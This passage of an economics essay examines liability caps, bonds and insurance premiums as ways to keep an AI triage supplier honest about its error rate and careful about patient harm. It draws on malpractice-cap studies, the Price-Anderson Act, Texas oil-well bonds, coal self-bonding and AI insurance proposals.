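Even if a court enforces the whole schedule, the hospital may not be paid in full, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The contract may also contain a liability cap, which limits the total the company must pay. Once the bill reaches either limit, the company pays nothing more for further errors.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the damage it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Suppose care costs x and an accident that does harm L happens with probability p(x). The best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company with assets y, less than L, can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Poorer companies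 therefore take less care, and the poorest take none. Companies also enter businesses they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

### Why a capped company claims zero errors

Suppose the contract caps the triage company's payments for errors at €8 million a year but leaves the fee per case uncapped. The tool's true error rate is 2%, and the company pays under the quadratic schedule.

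| Claimed error rate | Fees | Payments for 2,000 errors | Total without a cap | Total with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €9 million | €8 million | €17 million | €17 million |
| 2% | €4 million | €12 million | €16 million | €12 million |
| 1% | €1 million | €16 million | €17 million | €9 million |
| 0% | €0 | €20 million | €20 million | €8 million |

Without a cap, an honest claim is the cheapest for the company. With the cap, the company does best by claiming that its tool never makes a harmful error, which saves it €4 million compared with telling the truth. Under the schedule, a low claim brings a lower fee but a higher price per error. The cap removes most of that penalty and leaves the lower fee in place.

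A cap can have this effect even if an honest company would never reach it. With a cap of €15 million, if the company claimed 2%, it would owe €12 million for its errors, which is below the cap. But its total bill would be €16 million, while claiming zero would cost it only €15 million. The cap has to be above €16 million to keep this company honest.

The €8 million cap distorts claims less for better tools. A company with a true error rate below about 0.88% still does best by stating it, and every company above that rate claims zero. The hospital would get honest figures from its best suppliers, but all the others would appear to have lower error rates.

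The cap also weakens the incentive for care. At €10,000 per error, the company reaches the €8 million cap after 800 errors, which at a 2% rate happens in late May if the contract year starts in January. The second check on patients with chest pain costs €2 million a year and prevents 500 errors, but the remaining 1,500 would still take the company past the cap, so the check doesn't reduce what it pays for errors. The company drops the check, and patients suffer an extra €3 million of harm.

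Insolvency limits the total the company pays in fees and error payments. If it has only €8 million for both, every claim in the table costs it €8 million, so it will make whichever claim wins the most business. A company that reaches its cap in May carries on as before, but bankruptcy ends the business, which gives owners of a valuable company an extra reason to avoid it. They can protect themselves, however, by running the tool through a subsidiary with few assets.

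Shavell shows that a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care, works better against companies with limited assets. If the triage company could escape all payment for errors by running the chest-pain check, it would spend €2 million to save €8 million. But it would then pay nothing for its errors whatever error rate it had claimed, so the hospital would get the check but could not rely on the claimed rate. The rule also covers only precautions that the hospital can specify and verify.

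Shavell also considers mandatory insurance, minimum asset requirements, parent company liability, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties, but none is a complete solution. A minimum asset requirement, for example, could exclude a chemical company that can afford its expected losses of $100,000 but not the several million dollars that a bad accident would cost. A hospital can write some of these remedies into its contract by asking for a parent company guarantee or a bond.

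### Caps on malpractice damages

Medicine provides the best evidence on whether caps make people less careful. Many US states limit noneconomic damages in malpractice cases, which compensate for pain and suffering rather than lost wages or medical bills. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman 2022) describes one of the first such caps, a $250,000 limit that California adopted in 1975. Adjusted for inflation, the limit would have reached about $1.26 million by the end of 2021, but the state did not raise it until 2023.

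Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, using hospital records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 indicators of preventable harm. According to Needleman, they found that caps raised the rate of preventable harm by 16% and cut malpractice payouts per doctor by 31%. Their design is strong because it compares changes within states. The effect also appeared across many indicators, as it should if careless treatment was the cause. AHRQ, a US health agency, gives the same conclusion in *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), its notice of the published paper.

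The effect is surprisingly large. An earlier draft put the increase at 10% to 15%. Reviewing that draft on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom pointed out that few negligently injured patients sue, insurance pays most awards, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on that doctor's own record. Doctors also have moral and professional reasons to avoid harming patients. The indicators come from billing records and miss some injuries, and something else may have changed in the five states. In the earlier draft, the increase appeared gradually and there was no clear rise in deaths, which may explain why studies of mortality or of the first years after a reform found no effect.

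Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied births from 1989 to 2001 in *First Do No Harm?*, using a 10% sample from states whose laws changed. Caps increased caesarean sections by about 5%. Currie and MacLeod argue that hospitals and doctors earn roughly twice as much from a caesarean as from a normal delivery, and that fear of liability restrains some doctors who would otherwise perform too many. This contrasts with the common explanation that fear of lawsuits leads to unnecessary caesareans. The caps did not measurably affect the babies' health.

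Complications for mothers also rose in some of Currie and MacLeod's calculations, but the result depended on which states they included. The published version, *First Do No Harm* (2008), reports an increase. The draft also suggests that higher caps do less damage and that caps above about $720,000 have almost no effect on complications, though that estimate is imprecise. Overall, these results support Zabinski and Black.

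Another reform in the same data had the opposite effect. Under "joint and several" liability, a patient can collect the full award from any one defendant, even one who was only slightly at fault. When states limited this rule, caesareans fell by about 7% and preventable complications also fell. Currie and MacLeod think doctors took more care because they became more accountable for their own mistakes and less for other people's. A cap makes doctors less accountable for their own mistakes, because they owe nothing for damages above the limit.

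Most other studies find little or no effect on patients. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of liability risk and the quality of care. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. Of 12 studies of other measures, such as patient safety indicators, seven found no link and five found one in some analyses. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that care deteriorated after states adopted caps, but did find that care may improve when the law holds doctors to a higher clinical standard.

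Needleman objects that many of these studies were too small to detect a change in rare events, and says the estimates in all but one of the relevant studies were consistent with caps making care worse. This is a fair objection to reading "no significant effect" as "no effect", but Needleman was arguing for a higher cap in California and relied heavily on a single study.

The latest review is more favourable to caps. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) examined more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce medical spending without harming patients. A hospital association funded the work. The review includes the extreme case of military doctors, who are immune from malpractice suits when they treat active-duty patients on bases. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that this immunity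 reduced hospital spending, and they found no evidence that it affected birth outcomes. But the review also lists Zabinski and Black's result and another study in which deaths from medical complications rose after caps.

Many of these studies can test for a causal effect, but their results conflict on whether there is one. Caps may have led to more non-fatal injuries in hospitals, and they probably had little effect on deaths. The studies measure injuries and treatment, so they don't show whether hospitals spent less on safety. They also cover people whose insurers already paid most of the bill. A triage company that paid for every audited error out of its own funds would lose a much stronger incentive to avoid errors when it reached a cap, and it would have no professional oath to replace that incentive.

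### The limit for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators owe the public after an accident. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident does more damage than that, all the operators contribute. It puts the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With the surcharge and the site's own insurance, the total is just over $16 billion.

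The money could take years to arrive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners don't have to contribute more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. If the damage exceeds the limit, Congress has to approve further compensation, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

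Liability gives an operator little incentive to prevent accidents, even when the damage is well below the limit. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurer pays $500 million and the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion equally, so the operator at fault pays $100 million for its reactor, or 1% of the damage. The other operators pay the same amount per reactor, although they did nothing wrong.

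The government could have made up for this by charging riskier plants more for their protection. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that the government instead set indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed numbers. An operator could reduce that fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by training its staff better. A triage schedule would have the same flaw if it charged by the number of computers running the tool.

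Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the protection they receive above it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated roughly $600,000. These estimates depend on the probability of an accident, which is too rare for anyone to measure how likely it is. A hospital with 2,000 errors a year could value a cap much more accurately. In the capped example, the company pays €8 million instead of the €16 million it would owe for an honest claim without a cap, so the cap is worth €8 million a year to it.

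These figures don't show that the limit made reactors less safe, because the act covers every commercial reactor in the country and leaves no uncapped American plants for comparison. No accident, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, has done more damage to the public than the first layer of insurance could cover. The weaker incentive is therefore theoretical, and other forces may well outweigh it. The regulator licenses and inspects every plant, and an operator that causes a meltdown loses an expensive reactor. After Three Mile Island, the industry also set up an institute to inspect its members' plants. Operators have a further reason to support these inspections because they share the cost of each other's accidents. A company whose triage tool misranks patients has less to lose than a reactor operator, because it still has a working tool afterward.

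The act may have increased the money available to victims. Without it, an operator with $100 million in assets could have gone bankrupt after a serious accident and left most victims unpaid. Supporters quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2018) argue that the act assures compensation that ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all. So a cap with compulsory insurance can be better for victims than unlimited liability for a company that can't pay.

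Trout would keep government indemnity for AI disasters that no insurer could cover, but replace the crude fees. Developers would pay according to the risk estimated by a panel of experts that includes the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay experts whose answers were more common than the panel had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. A developer would still gain by understating the risk that determines its own fee, so Trout suggests leaving its answer out of that calculation. This might help with catastrophes, for which there are no past errors to count, but a hospital can count a triage tool's errors and does better to do so.

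### The limit for offshore oil spills

Before 2010, US law capped an offshore oil company's liability for spill damage at $75 million, plus the full cost of the clean-up. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

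BP said it would not rely on the limit, and a court later found the company grossly negligent, so the limit would not have protected it anyway. BP eventually put its total cost at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the limit, but that total includes clean-up costs and fines that the limit never covered.

The accident is therefore poor evidence that the cap made BP careless. Every company drilling in American waters had the same cap, so nobody can compare BP with an uncapped rival. A large company could also have foreseen that a serious blowout would probably involve a broken safety rule, and that politicians and customers would not let it pay only $75 million. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed weak federal oversight as well as the companies' decisions. The cap probably mattered more to small drillers, which had less reputation to protect. A large spill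 would have bankrupted some of them with or without a cap.

The exceptions to a liability cap are more useful to a hospital than the cap itself. Suppose the triage company's €8 million cap applies only if its errors are at most 10% above the number it claimed. A company that claims zero and makes 2,000 errors then pays the full €20 million. If it claims about 1.9%, it can expect to stay within the margin and pay about €11.6 million, slightly less than it would pay for claiming exactly 2%. The exception therefore removes most of the incentive to understate the error rate.

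But it makes the bill jump suddenly. For a company that claimed 1.9%, the 2,091st error would add almost €5 million, so the company would have a strong reason to hide or dispute errors as its count neared that number. It would also do little to encourage care below the margin, where errors beyond the cap still add nothing to the bill. And it can't recover €20 million from a company that has less than that.

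### The case for a cap

Without a cap, a small company may be unable to offer its tool. A start-up with €3 million can't credibly promise to pay €16 million a year, and an insurer is unlikely to sell it a policy without a maximum. With a cap, the company, its investors and its insurer know how much they can lose. Trout similarly argues that government indemnity makes the legal environment more predictable and insurance more affordable. If only the largest suppliers can sign the contract, the hospital may end up with a worse tool at a higher price.

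The nuclear regulator says the Price-Anderson limit has helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. After Deepwater Horizon, members of Congress proposed raising the offshore liability limit to $10 billion, and opponents argued that only the biggest oil companies could then afford to drill. The proposal failed. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement of how many companies a cap brings into a market.

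Studies of malpractice caps again provide better evidence. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, most studies find that caps reduce the number of claims. Earlier studies also found lower insurance premiums, but two later ones found no effect. Several studies found that caps increased the number of doctors, and one found an increase only in rural areas. *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) examined nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005 and found no evidence that the total number of doctors treating patients rose. Caps may therefore help attract suppliers in some markets, but a hospital shouldn't assume they will.

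Caps that help a young industry can remain in place after it matures. Congress first passed the Price-Anderson Act for a ten-year term. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) reports that the act now runs until the end of 2065, 108 years after it was passed. A hospital can avoid this by giving its cap an expiry date.

The hospital can also set the cap high enough to keep claims honest. The quadratic schedule permits claims up to 5%, and an honest company at that limit would pay €25 million a year. If payments for errors are capped at €25 million, a company with an error rate of 5% or less never pays less by claiming zero than by claiming its true rate. Without the cap, a company with a 5% error rate could owe €50 million by claiming zero, so the cap halves the largest expected bill. An insurer then knows the most it could have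 to pay, and the schedule still works as long as the company can pay up to that amount.

A lower cap makes sense if the hospital mainly wants to attract suppliers, but it should then stop treating the claimed error rate as informative. It would do better to audit the tool before buying it and to require particular precautions, such as the chest-pain check. If the hospital doesn't compensate patients for losses above the cap, the patients bear those losses and in effect subsidise the company.

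### Caps in AI companies' contracts

AI companies' standard contracts set low caps. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement for businesses limits each side's total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms use the same measure. Both contracts also exclude indirect losses. OpenAI's terms for individual users cap liability at the previous twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

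More generous promises are also capped, at $10 million for Cognition's guarantee and €15 million for the Mosaic and Munich Re policy. Whether either cap is too low depends on how much loss the software can cause.

Capping liability at twelve months' payments suits a software company because the most it can owe rises with its revenue, but the cap doesn't depend on how much harm the software does. If the hospital pays the triage company €80 a case, a year's payments come to €8 million, the cap at which claiming zero cost the company least. If the hospital negotiates a discount to €40 a case, the cap falls to €4 million, so the company has less to lose from mistakes, although the tool still harms 2,000 patients.

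The cap between the triage company and its model developer may be much lower still. Suppose the company pays the developer €1 million a year for the model, and the model causes all 2,000 errors. At €6,000 each, the errors do €12 million of harm, but a cap of twelve months' fees limits the company's recovery to €1 million. After 167 errors, about a month into the year, the developer owes nothing more under the contract. It may still improve the model to keep its customers, but the company can't rely on the developer's stated error rate as it could if the developer had to pay for every error.

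These caps bind only the businesses that agreed to them, so an injured patient who hasn't signed the developer's contract may still be able to sue the developer. If the patient sues the hospital instead, the hospital may have to pay the full loss and then recover only part of it from its supplier. Before it agrees on a price per error, the hospital should therefore read the clause that caps the total and check whether its supplier could pay even that much.

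## Securing payment with bonds

A hospital that doubts its supplier could pay can demand a bond before the tool goes live. A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, set aside to cover later payments. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, describes how US law requires such security from mines, landfills, oil wells, nuclear plants and ships carrying oil, because many polluters had gone bankrupt or disappeared before anyone could collect from them. The company loses the bond only through errors on real patients, unlike a stake paid before a test.

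### Forms of bond

| Form | Who provides the money | What it costs the company | What the price depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The company, through an account at an independent bank | The return it could have earned elsewhere | Interest rates, not the tool |
| Letter of credit | A bank, which promises to pay the hospital under stated conditions | An annual fee, and often collateral | The company's credit |
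| Surety bond | A guarantor, usually an insurance company | An annual premium, and sometimes collateral | Mainly the risk of bankruptcy |
| Pooled fund | Many companies together | A contribution or a tax | Often nothing about the individual company |

A letter of credit gives the hospital almost immediate access to the money. If the supplier disputes the withdrawal, it has to prove its case, whereas without the letter the hospital would have to sue. A surety generally pays only if the supplier defaults, and can then demand the money back from the supplier. The surety's premium therefore reflects the supplier's finances more than the quality of its tool.

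The US Government Accountability Office's *Surface Coal Mining* describes pooled funds that combine bonds, taxes on coal production and other money. Boyd criticises similar state funds for leaking petrol tanks because the taxes that financed the funds didn't reflect how safely each owner operated. A triage pool with equal contributions would have the same fault.

An independent bank or trustee should hold the money, rather than the hospital or the company. It can pay out what is owed when the auditor certifies the error count, and return the rest. If harm can take 90 days to appear and the reviewers need two more months, the bond for one calendar year has to stay in place until the end of the following May. The next year's bond starts in January, so the company needs both bonds in place for five months.

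A guarantee can ensure that the hospital gets paid without giving the company a reason to be honest. Suppose the triage company has no assets, and a surety guarantees €16 million without taking collateral. If the company falsely claims zero errors, the surety pays and cannot recover the money, so the lie costs the company nothing. A sensible surety would foresee this and demand collateral or inspect the tool. The calculations below assume that the company ultimately loses whatever the bond pays out.

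### How large the bond has to be

If the hospital can collect nothing beyond the bond, the bond works like a liability cap of the same size. It therefore has to cover the honest company's whole bill under the quadratic schedule, including the fees. At a 2% error rate, the company expects to owe €12 million for its errors, but if the bond were only that large, the company could save €4 million by claiming an error rate of zero.

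The table gives the company's yearly cost in millions of euros.

| True error rate | Honest claim | Claiming zero, €12 million bond | Claiming zero, €16 million bond | Claiming zero, €25 million bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 16 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3% | 21 | 12 | 16 | 25 |
| 4% | 24 | 12 | 16 | 25 |
| 5% | 25 | 12 | 16 | 25 |

If the true error rate is 2%, a €16 million bond makes claiming a rate of zero cost the company exactly as much as reporting the true rate. If each percentage point of claimed accuracy also brings in €500,000 a year in sales, claiming zero earns the company an extra €1 million, and the bond has to be about €17 million.

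The hospital doesn't know the true rate when it sets the bond. If the rate is 3%, a €16 million bond lets the company save €5 million by claiming zero. As with the cap, a €25 million bond is enough for every rate the schedule allows.

The hospital can accept a smaller bond from a company that claims a higher error rate, since that company pays more in fees. The fees and the bond only have to add up to €25 million. A company that claims 1% would post €24 million, one that claims 2% would post €21 million, and one that claims 4% would post €9 million. The drawback is that a company with an excellent tool has to post almost the largest bond.

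### Texas oil and gas producers

The strongest evidence that bonds change behaviour comes from Texas. An oil or gas well can pollute groundwater if its owner abandons it unplugged. Texas began requiring financial security from producers in 1991 but offered cheap alternatives to a bond. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 2020*, a producer with an acceptable record could pay a $100 fee, and others could pay 3% of the bond's value or pledge personal property.

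A 2001 law removed the personal-property option, raised the 3% fee to 12.5%, and restricted the fee for good records to cases where bonds were not available at a reasonable price. The standard bond was $2 per foot of well depth, or a blanket sum of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. The rule took effect for each firm at its annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet.

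The rule increased the share of firms leaving the industry by five to seven percentage points in its first year. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives these annual exit rates:

| | Year before | First year of the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Largest fifth of firms | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Firms in the smallest group had revenue of at most about $26,600 a year, roughly the size of the smallest blanket bond. Some of them may have exited only a little sooner than they would have anyway, since exits were unusually low the year after.

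Departing firms abandoned an average of about 0.08 wells per lease they operated before the rule and about 0.025 after it. The total fell from about 16 abandoned wells a month to three. When Boomhower gave larger firms more weight, the decline was 65% overall and 76% among the smallest four fifths of firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas, fell by 69%.

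Neighbouring Louisiana did not introduce the rule, so comparing the two states helps check whether something else caused these changes. Relative to Louisiana, exits in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points and blowouts fell by 51%. The share of departing firms that abandoned wells also fell, by almost the same amount as in the Texas figures alone. Blowouts are rare, so the exact size of their decline is uncertain, and the comparison does not cover water violations.

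Much of the improvement came from a change in which firms were drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left and production shifted to larger firms, whose violation rates hardly changed. Output from the smallest four fifths of firms fell by about 5%.

The bonds were often much smaller than the damage they were meant to cover. A producer with ten wells could post $2,500 per well, while Boomhower estimates that plugging and cleaning up a well costs the state $14,300 on average. The rule therefore probably worked partly by excluding firms that no surety would back on affordable terms.

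A small bond might exclude the worst triage suppliers in the same way. It would not make the others state their error rates honestly, because a supplier saves money by claiming zero errors whenever the bond is smaller than the bill it would owe if it reported honestly. Texas producers did not have to predict their damage, so the study cannot show whether bonds make such predictions more honest.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

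American coal companies must restore the land they mine. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) explains that federal law let some of them guarantee the cost based on their own finances, without collateral or an outside guarantor. This practice, called self-bonding, saved them the cost of a bond. Of the mining and energy activities GAO reviewed, only surface coal mining was eligible for it.

Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest U.S. coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. The Western Organization of Resource Councils, a campaign group, puts their self-bonds, which are promises without security, at $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) puts them at $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. Neither figure measures the losses that taxpayers eventually bore.

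Regulators then had little bargaining power. Public News Service (2016) reports that they accepted $75 million from Arch in place of a clean-up obligation of almost $500 million, and $61 million from Alpha in place of more than $400 million. Insisting on proper bonds at that point might have forced the companies to stop operating. GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

A self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay, becomes worthless in the bankruptcy it is supposed to cover. Boyd adds that regulators who accept one have to keep checking the company's accounts, which environmental agencies have not traditionally been good at. Hospitals have not traditionally been good at it either. A parent company's guarantee has the same weakness as a self-bond if the parent depends on the same business.

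Proper bonds can also fail if nobody updates their amounts. The Hamilton Project (2023) noted that the federal minimum for an oil and gas lease had been $10,000 since 1960 and no longer covered even routine restoration. The government raised the minimum in 2024 to $150,000 per lease, or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), which puts the average clean-up cost at $71,000 per well. The statewide bond therefore covers about seven wells, however many the operator has. The group also says that a rule proposed in June 2026 could reverse the increase. The triage hospital can avoid this problem by setting the bond per case and updating it whenever prices change.

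Companies can also sell their obligations. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells, and the problem was worst when the buyer was small. Smaller firms can sometimes run old wells more cheaply, but a sale can also move the clean-up cost to a firm that will never pay it. If the triage company transfers its contract, its bond should stay in force until the new operator posts its own.

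### Objections to bonds

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, drew on research about workers who post a bond and lose it if they shirk. They examined three obstacles: moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions.

Moral hazard can affect the holder of a bond as well as the company that posts it. An employer who keeps the bonds of workers who shirk gains by accusing honest workers of shirking. A hospital that kept forfeited money would have the same incentive. This is another reason to use independent reviewers and to pay the money to patients and an outside fund. The company still needs a say in choosing the reviewers.

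If the triage company could earn 10% a year in its own business and a deposit account pays 3%, a €16 million cash deposit costs it €1.12 million a year in forgone earnings. A surety bond may be cheaper. Boyd reports annual prices, mostly from the 1990s, of about 1% to 3% of the amount covered, which would be €160,000 to €480,000 for a €16 million bond. But those prices were for environmental obligations, and a surety with little experience of AI errors might charge more or demand collateral for the full amount.

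Shogren and colleagues questioned whether financial markets would supply bonds at a reasonable cost. Boyd replies that they generally have. Before the US tightened its security rules for oil spills from ships, the cost was estimated at $450 million a year in the worst case. Two years after the rules took effect, annual premiums came to $70 million. Established insurers had refused to provide the guarantees, but new firms provided them instead. Boyd also cites an exception from the 1980s, when small and medium-sized coal operators struggled to get surety bonds without posting large amounts of collateral.

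The hospital can also reduce the amount the company has to post by paying the company later. Shogren and colleagues consider a similar substitute for a worker's bond, in which pay rises over time. In the earlier example, the hospital returned €15 million to the company as a lump sum. If it holds that money in trust until the count is final, the company needs to post only €1 million more to reach €16 million. However, the company then has to run the tool for more than a year before it receives the money.

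More frequent billing also reduces the bond required. If the hospital counts errors monthly and bills for them after the 90-day wait, about four months of errors are outstanding at any time. The bond then has to cover a third of a year, or about €5.3 million instead of €16 million. For this to work, the company must top up the bond after each bill, and the hospital must stop using the tool as soon as the company fails to do so.

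A bond doesn't remove the legal restrictions. If a court regards the surcharge for a false claim as a penalty, the company can probably recover that part of the money. But the company would have to sue, which spares the hospital from pursuing a company that might be insolvent by the time the hospital won.

### Small suppliers and competition

In Texas, moving production from small firms to large ones reduced pollution because many of the small firms had poor records. But a new AI company may have a better triage tool than an established rival and still be unable to post €16 million. The bond would then favour the richer supplier over the more accurate one, and the hospital might pay more for a worse tool.

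Texas legislators debated a similar problem in 2003, when a bill proposed cheaper alternatives to bonds for oil and gas producers with good records. According to the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), supporters said that bonds had become too expensive for many small producers after September 2001, and that only a handful had obtained the exemption meant for responsible firms. Opponents replied that the proposed fee could be less than a quarter of the cost of plugging one well, leaving taxpayers and responsible producers to pay the rest.

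Supporters also objected that a firm with 100 wells had to post the same $250,000 as one with 1,000. Setting the triage bond per case avoids this problem. At a true error rate of 2%, the bond must be €160 per case, or €80,000 for a clinic with 500 cases a year. A start-up could begin with 10,000 of the large hospital's cases and post €1.6 million, or about €530,000 with monthly billing. It could take on more cases as its income grew, and the hospital would learn how the tool performs before relying on it for everyone.

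### Proposals for AI companies

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the proposal for AI agents that handle money, providers would post collateral similar to a bond. Adapting this to triage would mean holding the collateral for months after each decision, because harm to a patient takes longer to establish than a failed payment.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The institute argues that these developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or repair the underlying model. The triage company could be one of these smaller companies. Strict liability would let an injured patient also claim from the developer, but the patient would still depend on the developer's ability to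 pay. If the developer also had to post a bond that the hospital could draw on directly, the hospital could ask the triage company for a smaller one.

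## Insuring the schedule and reading the premium

A company that cannot post a €16 million bond might buy insurance instead. The insurer pays what the company owes for harmful errors and charges a premium based on how many errors it expects. A hospital could try to infer the error rate from the premium. But the premium also covers other things, and insurance can remove the company's reason to state its error rate honestly.

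### Calculating a premium

Suppose the triage company has claimed its true error rate of 2% under the quadratic schedule, so it owes €6,000 per error. It buys a policy with a deductible of €1,000, which means it pays the first €1,000 for each error itself. The insurer could calculate the premium in four steps:

1. Multiply the frequency of errors, 2%, by the exposure, 100,000 cases. The result is 2,000 errors.
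2. Multiply by the severity. After the deductible, the insurer pays €5,000 per error, or €10 million a year.
3. Add a margin for correlated losses, which hit many customers at once. A margin of 10% brings the total to €11 million.
4. Divide by 0.9, so that 10% of the premium is left for administration and profit. The premium is €12.2 million.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a similar formula in a blueprint for insuring AI agents. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance. Their formula is:

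premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

"System" adjusts for the tool's safeguards, "sector" for the industry that uses it, and "accumulation" for correlated losses. With a severity of €5,000, an accumulation factor of 1.1 and the other two factors set to 1, the formula also gives €12.2 million. The €6,000 already reflects the harm that errors do in a hospital, so an insurer that also raised the sector factor for healthcare would charge the company twice for that harm.

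The blueprint proposes estimating severity from past incidents and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, probability from tests under realistic conditions, and exposure from records of how much customers use the system. Insurers usually measure exposure by company size or revenue, which are poor guides to how many patients a triage tool ranks.

The insured company pays an average of €14.2 million a year, including the deductible, for errors that would cost it €12 million without insurance. It gets little in return, because 2,000 errors a year are largely predictable. A policy that pays only for errors beyond the first 2,000 each year makes more sense. If errors are independent, the average excess is about 18 errors a year, and the insurer can expect to pay about €106,000. If there is also a 5% chance each year that a faulty software update adds 2,000 errors, the expected payment rises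 to about €700,000, most of it to cover the faulty update.

### When one model fails everywhere

An insurer can cope with a one-in-20-year event if it hits different customers in different years. Suppose it sells this policy to the suppliers of 100 hospitals, one for each hospital, and charges each supplier €700,000, ignoring costs and profit. If the suppliers use unrelated models, about five will have a faulty update in a typical year. The insurer collects €70 million and pays out about the same amount. If all 100 use the same model, one faulty update costs the insurer €1.2 billion, or about 17 years of premiums.

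Tools that share a model tend to fail together because an update can reach every customer on the same day, and an attack that works against one tool may work against the others. The tools may also make the same mistakes on unusual symptoms. An insurer that overlooked a constant mistake of this kind would charge every customer too little, even though the mistake wouldn't cause a sudden jump in claims.

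*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows why signing up more customers doesn't remove the risk of a shared failure. Let q be the chance of a shared failure in a given year, and D the extra cost per customer when it happens. As the number of customers grows, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer approaches √(q(1 − q)) × D. If q is 5% and D is €12 million per hospital, that is about €2.6 million, however many hospitals the insurer covers. If the hospitals' models failed independently, it would be about €260,000 for 100 hospitals and would keep shrinking as more joined.

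According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. An insurer could limit how many customers with the same model it accepts, buy reinsurance or charge a larger margin. The blueprint sets the margin as a multiple of expected losses, which is a rough method because the margin for a tool with a 2% error rate is twice that for a tool with a 1% rate, even if a faulty update would add 2,000 errors to both. Xu and colleagues instead add a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

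### Working back from the premium

The margins make it hard to infer the error rate from the price. A premium of €12.2 million fits an error rate of 2% with a 10% margin for correlated losses, but also a rate of about 1.5% with a 50% margin. The hospital should therefore ask the insurer how many errors it expects, or it could ask one insurer to quote for two competing tools on the same terms. The margins would largely cancel out when the quotes are compared, so if one quote is twice the other, the insurer probably expects about twice as many errors from that tool.

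Hospitals rarely see these quotes. A company can approach five insurers and show the hospital only the cheapest offer, which may come from the insurer that most underestimated the AI's error rate. The company also has a reason to understate that rate to insurers, since a lower rate means a lower premium. Insurers can often refuse to pay if an applicant lied about something important, which discourages lying but may leave the hospital unpaid when a lie is discovered.

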